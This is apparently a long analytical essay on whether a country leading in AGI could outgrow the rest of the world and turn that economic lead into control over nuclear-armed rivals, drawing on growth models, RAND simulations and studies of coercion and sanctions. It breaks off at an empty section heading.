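An intelligence explosion can't go on for ever, because at some point the software will be about as good as the available computers allow. Further progress will then depend on building more computers. Davidson argues that trailing countries would then get AI nearly as good as the leader's. If the leader's robot factories still needed years to outgrow everyone else's, those countries might have time to catch up in industry too.

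Kokotajlo doubts there would be such a pause, because he expects the explosion in software and the expansion of industry to overlap. He thinks that by the time a country six months behind had comparable AI, the leader might already own more than half of the world's productive capacity, measured by its usefulness for further growth. The leader could then stop trading with other countries and outgrow them.

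Davidson accepts that a leader who got that far within six months of software progress slowing down could outgrow the world, but he questions whether factories can multiply so quickly. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's productive capital and everyone else's capital stays the same. To own half within six months, the leader would have to triple its capital, which means doubling it about every four months. A country that started with 5 per cent would need to double its capital every six weeks. Davidson says it is hard to know whether even a doubling time of three months is possible so soon. Kokotajlo doesn't treat his fastest scenario as certain either. He puts the chance that superintelligences could get from a data centre to working nanobots (microscopic robots) in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

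Existing companies could also slow the leader down. In Davidson's example, a country with superintelligence would want ASML's machines and its engineers' knowledge, but ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the follower. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy the company, bribe its staff, hack its data or get the same parts from its suppliers. Davidson thinks hacking would fail because companies like ASML keep their most valuable data on computers with no internet connection and in people's heads. He expects rebuilding ASML's factories from scratch would take many months, even for a superintelligence.

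Those months matter because ASML can bargain only if a second buyer will soon appear, so Davidson considers sabotage the strongest part of Kokotajlo's case. A leader that could delay everyone else's superintelligence by years instead of months would not have to share its gains with ASML or anyone else, and its factories would have time to multiply even at a moderate pace.

Sabotage could make a lead last when it would otherwise be likely to shrink. But the target would be China, which has nuclear weapons and would notice its data centres failing one after another. The leader could keep its advantage this way only if China chose not to retaliate or had already lost the means to do so.

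## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that stayed ahead in AI for long enough might come to dominate without attacking anyone, by growing so much faster than other countries that it eventually produced most of the world's output. Aschenbrenner makes a version of this claim in Situational Awareness. He thinks full automation could plausibly raise growth to tens of per cent a year, and that within a decade at most the leader's output would far exceed that of the countries behind it.

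### Steady growth

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose a country of that size grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's starts at one-third and rises by about 26 per cent a year (1.30 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.26). That ratio has to triple for the country to produce half of world output, grow 27-fold for it to produce 90 per cent, and grow 297-fold for it to produce 99 per cent.

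years needed = ln(required increase in the ratio) ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.03)

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 16.7 | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 30% | 20% | 13.7 | 41.2 | 71.1 |
| 100% | 3% | 1.7 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

If the leader's economy grows 30 per cent a year and the rest of the world's grows 3 per cent, the leader's share of world output passes half in about 5 years, 90 per cent in about 14 and 99 per cent in about 25. Its share would be 77 per cent after the decade Aschenbrenner considers, so his conclusion follows if the growth rates are right and the gap between them lasts.

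The gap between the leader's growth rate and the rest of the world's matters more than the leader's rate alone. If AI and robots spread abroad and raise growth elsewhere to 20 per cent, the leader needs nearly 14 years to reach half of world output, even though its own economy is growing as fast as before.

No large economy has grown by 30 per cent a year. China's grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for about three decades after 1980, largely by adopting technology that other countries had invented. At 10 per cent, a leading country would need about 17 years to reach half of world output, and the American lead in AI is less than a year.

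Outgrowing other countries also doesn't make them poorer. By the time the leader in the 30 per cent example produced 90 per cent of world output, the rest of the world would be producing about 50 per cent more than at the start.

### Why a larger economy might pull away

The arithmetic above assumes, without explanation, that the leader grows faster. Tom Davidson offers an explanation in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. At present, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but it could if AI and robots were able to do all cognitive and physical work. More output would pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up.

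Davidson illustrates this with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strong the feedback is. The equation implies that the growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The larger country's relative lead therefore widens, whereas under ordinary exponential growth two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size.

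Suppose country A starts with an output of 25 and country B with 20. If k is 0.002, A's growth starts at 5 per cent a year and B's at 4.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's output ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 18 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 500 | 83 | 6 |

Most of the gap between A and B opens shortly before year 20, when the equation gives A an infinite output. That is impossible, so growth must slow before then. If shortages of energy or materials slowed it in year 15, A would be only twice as large as B.

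The leader's economy would have to double at least every couple of years to produce nearly all of the world's output. Davidson thinks this is plausible because the most advanced technology might allow AI and factories to double in weeks.

In this simple version, both countries start using AGI at the same time and the larger one wins. Reaching AGI first helps a country only if it makes the country larger or lets its growth start accelerating sooner.

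### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

Countries that trade with each other share machines, materials and ideas, so in the equation they count as one larger economy. If the United States cut itself off with 25 per cent of world output while the other countries kept trading with each other, their combined economy would at first grow three times as fast as the American one. A country acting alone therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

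Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that threshold. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Multiplying the American share of 25 per cent by eight would give 200 per cent, so the comparison only makes sense if it is applied to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent.

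The estimate depends heavily on the dates chosen. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1870 but only about threefold between 1700 and 1870, the period that includes the Industrial Revolution. Tripling the American ratio would bring the United States to 50 per cent, just reaching the threshold. Britain also took many decades to make these gains.

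A group of countries could pass the threshold more easily. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could in principle outgrow everyone else. China might also pass the threshold if it took the lead in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

### Cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs. One that stopped trading would have to reinvent much of what companies such as ASML already know.

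Davidson thinks a leader might accept this cost. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could go on to outgrow the others. Because the leader could withstand a sudden end to trade, it might be able to avoid one by demanding trade terms that preserved its advantage. It could also reduce its dependence gradually so that its output never fell.

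The faster the economy grows, the less the loss matters. An economy that doubles every month would recover from shrinking to a third of its size in about seven weeks, but one growing by 30 per cent a year would need about four years.

The example assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. If the leader instead started with 60 per cent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while the others lost half of theirs, both sides would produce the same amount and the leader would no longer have a majority.

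The United States would be vulnerable to such a loss now, because its AI boom relies on foreign factories. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that a surge in imports of chips and other AI-related goods held back American growth in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why factories abroad matter

Davidson considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to his argument. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so an American company might sell its AI to a German manufacturer, whose workers would follow the AI's instructions and use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. Their output would count towards the country's GDP, and its government could tax it.

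Who kept the profits would depend on competition. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profits, but if several companies competed, most of the profits might go to the German manufacturers. American investors might also buy up foreign factories over time, or AI companies might tell their systems not to help customers copy American inventions. Davidson leaves these possibilities open.

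The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. A ban that covered friendly democracies would also make Americans poorer in order to dominate their allies, which Davidson expects many Americans to dislike.

He describes two situations in which a government might do it anyway. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to control the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks the second is more likely.

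A coalition would also risk splitting. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. But a shared ideology could hold the coalition together, and a single country wouldn't have the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

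He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

#### A single company

A company would find it easier than a country to refuse deals that helped its competitors, but it would start with far fewer factories. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would have to double it nine times to overtake everyone else. If its monopoly on the best AI lasted another nine months, it would have to double its capital every month.

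He estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years. He later decided that much faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first. He still thinks the company would be unlikely to succeed, partly because the government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

### Claiming resources in space

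Davidson separately argues that a country could pull ahead by claiming resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could build and run industry throughout the solar system might increase its output up to a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. If it claimed nearly all of this energy first, it would dominate economically even if its share of output on Earth had been modest.

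That outcome requires a strong first-mover advantage. Without one, a country with 60 per cent of world output might end up with only 60 per cent of the resources in space, particularly if others saw what was happening and hurried to claim their own. Davidson doesn't try to settle which is more likely.

Even if countries divided the Sun's energy in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it runs out of things to invent, the others catch up and its share of output falls. But if it has used its lead to claim 90 per cent of the Sun's energy, it keeps that energy after everyone has the same technology.

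This argument is about what happens after a country has become dominant, or nearly so. It also concerns countries' relative shares, not their absolute wealth. A follower with only 1 per cent of the Sun's energy would still have more than ten million times the energy that now reaches Earth.

### RAND's model

In Davidson's equation, growth depends only on the size of the economy. The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, separates an AI lead into three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one:

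- Technology: how good each bloc's AI is.
- Deployment: how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy.
- Hardware: how many chips, data centres and power plants each bloc has to run it.

Each gap can widen the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The gaps narrow as other blocs copy the leader and catch up. A shortage of hardware also limits how much AI each bloc can use.

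When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, two equations determine whether an initial lead grows or fades:

yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The model measures the gaps as logarithms, so zero means the two blocs are equal. In theeqations, b is how much using AI improves the technology, and c is how much better AI encourages wider use. d is negative because the follower gradually adopts AI too. If a is negative, the follower also catches up in technology. If a is positive, a lead in technology widens on its own, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

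With a positive a, the lead always grows. With a negative a, it grows only if:

b × c > a × d

Suppose both gaps start at 1, and a and d are −0.2. If b and c are 0.1, each gap starts shrinking at 0.1 a year (−0.2 + 0.1), and the lead fades. If b and c are 0.3, each gap starts growing at 0.1 a year, even though the follower copies as fast as in the first case. A lead can therefore widen without an intelligence explosion if AI improves enough through use.

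Scarce hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect its lead. A richer bloc can build more data centres, which let it use more AI and earn still more. If this cycle is strong enough, the follower can't afford to catch up.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance. He says this doesn't mean the leader could force other countries to obey it.

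### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted between 3 and 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

| Length of initial advantage | Runs in which the gap closes (fast / slow investment) | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow investment) |
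|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader must gain about 26 per cent a year on the follower, which is roughly what happens if the leader grows by 30 per cent a year and the follower by 3 per cent.

In the remaining runs, the gap kept widening but stayed below 100-fold. The leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. These leads meet the model's condition for divergence but fall far short of economic domination.

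An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. This result depends heavily on the range chosen for a, which ran from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption, and the percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts.

Of the roughly 2,500 runs with an intelligence explosion, 1,942 (about 78 per cent) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 per cent) of the roughly 1,500 runs without one. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion had a 10 per cent chance would therefore put the overall chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 per cent, whereas about half of all the simulated runs reached one.

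The upper limit of 0.50 also comes from several assumptions. Sytsma starts with an estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months. He assumes that automated research would make that progress four times as fast, that half of it would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's gain would remain after others copied it. Together these give 0.53, which he rounds down.

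The model has no ceiling on how far technology can improve. Suppose a is 0.25 and the technology gap starts at 0.5. After ten years the logarithm is about 6, so the leader's technology is more than 400 times as good as the follower's, even without help from deployment. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap might settle at a very large size. The model also leaves out most trade and any alliances the follower might form.

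#### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it waited until the leader was five times as rich. He compared two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and rules on what governments can buy to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries.

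| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Even strong denial usually failed during an intelligence explosion, delaying the 100-fold gap by only about a year on average. Acting earlier raised its success rate to about 25 per cent. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial nearly always worked, though that result comes from only about 80 runs.

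A real follower might not be able to carry out these policies. The United States, the leader in AI, currently restricts China's access to chips. China's best equivalent is probably its control over the processing of rare-earth metals, which are needed to make many electronic products.

### Why many economists expect slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. One reason is that production requires many different tasks, and the slowest of them can hold back the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, argues that growth may therefore be limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve.

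Suppose making a product takes 90 hours of office work and 10 hours of manual work. If AI does all the office work almost instantly, each worker can make ten times as many products. Further improvements in AI then add almost nothing to output until someone also automates the manual work. A tenfold increase over 20 years is growth of about 12 per cent a year. That could still take a country from 25 to about 65 per cent of world output if everyone else grew by 3 per cent a year. But its advantage would then stop growing, and others could catch up by adopting the same AI.

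AGI does cognitive work, so without robots, manual work would remain a bottleneck. Forecasts of the fastest growth assume capable robots as well. Even with robots, an economy needs land, energy and minerals, and people may insist on human doctors, judges or priests. Mines and power stations also take time to approve and build.

Some estimates are low because they consider much weaker AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate only about 4.6 per cent of tasks in that time, and that automation would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent. AI has improved a lot since then, and neither assumption would hold for AGI, so the estimate is better evidence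 about a slow rollout of ordinary AI than about AGI.

More recent models allow for full automation but differ on how quickly it would raise growth. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. Computers take over every task that would otherwise hold growth back, and in the long run output grows only as fast as the supply of computing power. If so, the leading country would have to build chips and power stations faster than everyone else for many years to outgrow the rest of the world.

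In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, growth eventually explodes, but the slow tasks that people still do act as "weak links" and delay the explosion for decades. Such a delay would give rivals much longer to copy the leader.

Sytsma's main model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a lead in AI produces a smaller income gap than in the main model while human work still matters, but the same gap once AI does most of the work. The dispute is therefore partly about timing, and a short lead in AI could end during the slow early period.

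### American growth in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government raised its first estimate of 3.4 per cent partly because companies had invested more in AI infrastructure and software. If US output kept growing by 4.3 per cent a year and the rest of the world's by 3, the United States would take about 88 years to produce half of world output.

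Much of AI's contribution to GDP so far comes from spending on equipment. Building a data centre adds to GDP even before the AI inside it makes anyone more productive. According to Rainey, the first estimate showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, while home building shrank as data centres competed with it for resources.

Productivity is a better sign of whether AI is changing how much an economy can produce. US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the year to that quarter it rose by 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the same as the bureau's average of 2.2 per cent a year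 for the current business cycle up to the end of 2025.

These productivity figures came out before the government revised GDP upwards. The revision would probably add only two or three tenths of a percentage point to the yearly figure.

Newsroom America reports that manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of just 0.3 per cent in the third quarter. AI became far more capable in 2026, but there is no sign yet of factories multiplying as rapidly as the fastest growth forecasts require. These figures don't rule out a later acceleration, because they come from an economy in which people still do most of the physical work.

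## Can economic superiority be turned into control over a nuclear-armed state?

Suppose one country comes to produce most of the world's output. Its rival is much poorer but still has a government, an army and nuclear missiles. Economic growth leads to dominance only if the leading country can use its wealth to make the rival obey.

Winter-Levy doubts that wealth is enough to control a nuclear-armed state. He told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on matters it considers vital.

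The first ratio is a little high. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated that year's output at about $30.6 trillion for the United States and about $2.5 trillion for Russia, a ratio of 12. Adjusting for lower Russian prices reduces the ratio to about four, which better reflects how many soldiers and shells each country can pay for. The second ratio is about right. South Korea's central bank estimated North Korean output in 2024 at roughly $32 billion, a little over a thousandth of the American and South Korean total. North Korea publishes almost no statistics, so the true figure could be quite different.

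The argument would be circular if "vital" just meant whatever a state refuses to give up. North Korea's nuclear weapons are vital on any definition, because its leaders expect them to keep the regime in power. Whether Ukraine is vital to Russia is more debatable, because Russia could have withdrawn and kept all the territory it had held since 1991. It stayed, and its nuclear threats helped to limit how richer countries responded. Responsible Statecraft, which is generally sceptical of nuclear coercion, accepts that these threats had some effect.

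Nuclear weapons only partly explain North Korea's independence. The country defied the United States for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, partly because its artillery could shell Seoul and partly because China supported it. The ratio of 1,000 excludes China's economy, which is nearly 600 times the size of North Korea's.

Winter-Levy also cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and Mateusz adds Iraq. These wars are weaker evidence because none of the opponents had nuclear weapons. American forces and their Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban in about two months in 2001, and American forces reached Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003. The United States then struggled to establish friendly governments with casualties and spending its voters would accept. A country leading in AGI, with millions of robot soldiers and police, might not have that trouble. A nuclear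 deterrent works earlier, by making that country afraid to invade at all.

The wars do show that defeating an army and controlling a country are separate tasks. A leading country that managed to disarm its rival would still have to gain control of it.

### Power and resolve

The balance of power depends on which side has the stronger economy and armed forces, and the balance of resolve depends on which side will accept more risk to get its way. Between states without nuclear weapons, power matters most because the stronger side can fight and usually win. If both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, a fight to the finish would ruin both, so they compete by taking steps that make nuclear war more likely until one gives way.

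A simple model shows where wealth comes in. Suppose a government can either concede, and lose something it values, or stand firm and run some risk of nuclear war. It will stand firm as long as the risk is below a limit:

highest acceptable risk = value of what it would lose by conceding ÷ cost of nuclear war

Suppose the leading country demands that its rival close its AGI programme. The rival's government thinks its survival, which it values at 50, is at stake, while the leading country would lose only 5 by dropping the demand. Each would lose 100 in a nuclear war.

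| Situation | Leader's limit | Rival's limit |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 5% | 50% |
| Missile defences cut the leader's cost of war to 25 | 20% | 50% |
| The leader also thinks its survival is at stake (50), but has no defences | 50% | 50% |
| The leader thinks its survival is at stake and has the defences | None: it prefers war to conceding | 50% |

Wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so making the leader 100 times richer matters only if it also changes the cost of war or the leader's stake. Missile defence would lower the cost of war. Fear of the rival's AGI would raise the leader's stake, but the leader could have that fear whether it was rich or poor.

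Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that supporters of nuclear superiority confuse deterrence with compellence, which means making an adversary change its behaviour. Weapons that are good at preventing an attack may be little use for extracting concessions. Controlling a rival would require compellence on the issues it cares about most, where it often has more at stake because it is defending something it already has.

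### What studies of threats have found

In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened to use force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

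Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and other challengers 32 per cent. Nuclear-armed challengers whose target had no nuclear weapons succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for all other challengers. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, they found no reliable difference between the success rates of nuclear and non-nuclear challengers.

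The data don't support the explanation that nuclear states do badly because they make harder demands. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51 per cent of their demands, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands.

The study contains little about nuclear-armed targets. Of the roughly 40 failed threats by nuclear states, only four were against nuclear-armed states: three Soviet threats against China and an Indian threat against Pakistan in 2001. Many of the other failures still ended well for the challenger. For example, Iraq ignored the demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the American-led coalition then drove it out. A strong state can invade after a failed threat if the target has no nuclear weapons, but it may have to accept the refusal if the target has them.

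Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, argued that a state with the larger nuclear arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk, as in the second row of the table. Using another database of international crises, he found that states with larger arsenals than their opponents won more often. Kroenig (2013) also criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, because some versions of their analysis implied that states with weaker conventional forces were better at coercion. A reader replied that this result was statistically significant by the usual standard in only one of 69 versions.

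Kroenig's finding is fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed his 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents and found an error that made the result look too certain. When they corrected it and adjusted for the small sample, the probability of seeing so strong a link between superiority and winning if superiority made no difference rose from 0.3 per cent to about 7 per cent. They found a more consistent link between winning and having a secure second-strike capability, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

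The size of the gap between arsenals may matter too. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, found that the state with more nuclear weapons tended to win crises when the two arsenals were of similar size, but had no advantage when they were very unequal. They argue that a much weaker state gives way before a crisis begins unless giving way would also threaten its existence, so the crises that do occur are those in which the weaker side is desperate.

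Large differences in wealth could work similarly. A country that produced most of the world's output might settle many disputes in its favour without threatening anyone, so those disputes would not appear in databases of crises. But it would meet resistance if it demanded something like the end of a rival's AGI programme.

Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that both sides of this debate have drawn the wrong lessons, because most of the threats and crises each side counted had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found only ten compellent nuclear threats since 1945, about 30 per cent of which succeeded. In their theory, a large nuclear advantage helps most when it surprises the target, as it did Japan in 1945, because the target entered the conflict without taking it into account. A secret AI breakthrough might have the same effect. Economic growth is much less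 likely to, because rivals can watch it happen.

Wealth can also pay for conventional forces. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can use these to coerce a nuclear-armed rival if two conditions hold. The state must be able to win while keeping the fighting limited, for instance by staying inside a small area and not attacking the rival's submarine bases and mobile missiles. Its own nuclear forces must also be secure, so that the rival can't gain by escalating. According to the paper, such opportunities will probably be rare. A very rich leading country might have more of them, and could perhaps take a disputed island or break a blockade. A campaign to close every AGI laboratory in China would be far harder to keep limited.

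### Sanctions and exclusion from trade

Sanctions are the most familiar way to turn economic strength into pressure. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counts about a third of 174 cases as successes. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Researchers working with an earlier version found that sanctions at least partly met about half of their stated goals and fully met about 35 per cent, according to The New York Times (2022).

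These rates may overstate how well sanctions work. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition of the Hufbauer study had counted as successes, and agreed with only five. He thought rebellions or military threats often explained the outcome better, according to an interview in the NZ Herald. But figures that cover only imposed sanctions leave out countries that gave in to the threat alone.

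Whether sanctions succeed also depends on their aim. According to Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, about 40 per cent of sanctions in defence of human rights succeed at least partly, but sanctions meant to destabilise a government or change a specific policy fail much more often. The average success rate therefore probably overstates what sanctions could do to a nuclear-armed state on a vital matter. Nearly every country has sanctions on North Korea, which has kept its nuclear weapons. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scholars agreed almost unanimously that sanctions would hurt Russia's economy but not persuade it to leave.

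South Africa is a partial exception. It secretly had a few nuclear bombs in the 1980s, when foreign sanctions added to the pressure on its government to end apartheid. The government gave up both white minority rule and the bombs. But most of the pressure came from South Africans themselves, against whom nuclear weapons were useless, and the bombs could not have reached Washington or London.

A country that led in AGI would have some advantages over earlier governments that imposed sanctions. Iacoviello writes that sanctions work best when the country imposing them can bear its own losses, when the target can't find other trading partners, and when the target believes that complying will bring relief. A country with 90 per cent of world output could easily bear the losses, and its rival would have few other trading partners.

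Even so, losing access to the leader's technology wouldn't stop the rival from making what it already knew how to make. China could feed its people and build missiles before AGI existed. China would also find it hard to believe a promise of relief in exchange for its nuclear weapons, because once it gave them up, it would have no means of enforcing the bargain.

Restricting trade can still weaken a rival without changing its policies. Wilse-Samson's *Historical Cases and Contemporary Applications* credits CoCom, the Western export control system during the Cold War, with degrading Soviet military capabilities for four decades. The Soviet Union nonetheless built the largest nuclear arsenal in history.

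### Buying allies, assets and people

Amodei's plan for a coalition that shares the benefits of AI could work well on countries that have no strong quarrel with the leading country. A rival without allies would have fewer markets, bases and votes in international bodies.

The Soviet Union went through something like this. It lost its Eastern European allies in 1989 and its own outer republics in 1991, and Russia was then too weak to stop several of its former allies from joining NATO. This isolation gave the West hegemony over much of Europe, but not control over Moscow. Russia kept its nuclear forces and chose its own governments, and three decades later it was strong enough to invade Ukraine.

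A country could also try to buy its rival's economy. Forethought asks whether American AI companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital. If they owned most of China's factories, they could decide what those factories made and where the profits went. They would keep that control only as long as the Chinese government respected their property rights. In 2023, Russia took control of the local businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg, and neither France nor Denmark could send troops to get them back. A nuclear deterrent protects a government that seizes foreign property, just as it protects one that refuses to hand over territory.

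The leading country might try to buy officials instead. Western governments froze many of the houses, yachts and bank accounts that rich Russians held in the West in 2022, but the war in Ukraine went on because the owners had little influence over the one man who could end it. Bribes would be more useful if they reached the people who operate nuclear weapons. An attacker who had secretly paid enough submarine commanders to disobey a launch order wouldn't need to find their submarines. But that would be a way of disarming the rival, and as with a cyberattack on nuclear command, the attacker couldn't be sure it would work, since some commanders might not keep the bargain.

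Money has bought disarmament when the seller was willing. From 1993 to 2013, Russia sold the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium it no longer needed, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, to be diluted into fuel for power stations. Russia received roughly $17 billion and kept several thousand warheads.

### An arms race the rival can't afford

Some people think the United States won the Cold War by making the Soviet Union spend so much that it collapsed. In this account, President Reagan's military build-up and his proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, began a competition that the Soviet economy couldn't sustain. A country that leads in AGI could do the same on a far larger scale.

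Defence spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy. The CIA estimated in the 1980s that it took about 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet output, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to spend less, which gave him a reason to sign arms treaties and withdraw troops from Eastern Europe.

But the timing doesn't fit the claim that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up with Reagan. Soviet military spending was already very high before he took office, and the CIA estimated that it grew by only a few per cent a year in the 1980s, without a surge like the American one. Soviet scientists advised against copying the missile shield because decoys and extra missiles could counter it for less money. The economy had other serious problems, including decades of slowing growth and a halving of oil prices in 1986. Gorbachev's reforms then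 weakened the Communist Party's control over the republics.

The United States also didn't control the Soviet collapse. In August 1991, President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned against "suicidal nationalism", because he feared what might happen if the Soviet Union broke up. Ukrainians voted for independence four months later. The arms race may have contributed to the collapse, but it took more than 40 years, and Russia emerged with thousands of nuclear weapons and a government that Washington hadn't chosen.

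A country with an economy 100 times as large as its rival's could outspend that rival on defence by a wider margin than the Soviet Union ever faced. If the leader spent 5 per cent of its output and the rival spent 20 per cent, the leader would still spend 25 times as much.

However, the rival doesn't have to match this spending, because it only needs enough nuclear weapons for some to survive an attack and be used to retaliate. It doesn't need more of them just because the leader buys more tanks. North Korea built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles with an economy about a thousandth the size of its opponents'. The leader can force its rival to keep spending only by threatening its ability to retaliate, for example with interceptors that are cheaper than the missiles they stop.

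### Paying for a disarming strike

That leaves the most direct use of wealth, which is to pay for ways to destroy, block or intercept the rival's nuclear weapons, and here a huge economy would help. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a national missile defence would cost $1.2 trillion, about 4 per cent of one year's American output. If the economy were 100 times as large and the price stayed the same, the share would be 0.04 per cent. The leading country could also afford several kinds of defence, and hundreds of thousands of underwater drones to search for submarines.

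Money would not remove the risk of a shared flaw or let the leader rehearse the attack. Rivals would also see construction on this scale and could respond while the leader's economy was only two or three times the size of theirs.

If a nuclear-armed rival won't give way voluntarily, the economic route depends on at least one of the military routes. The leader would have to spend its wealth on developing a disarming strike, missile defence or cyberattack that worked. Without one, it would still be bargaining with a country that could destroy its cities.

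### A gap without precedent

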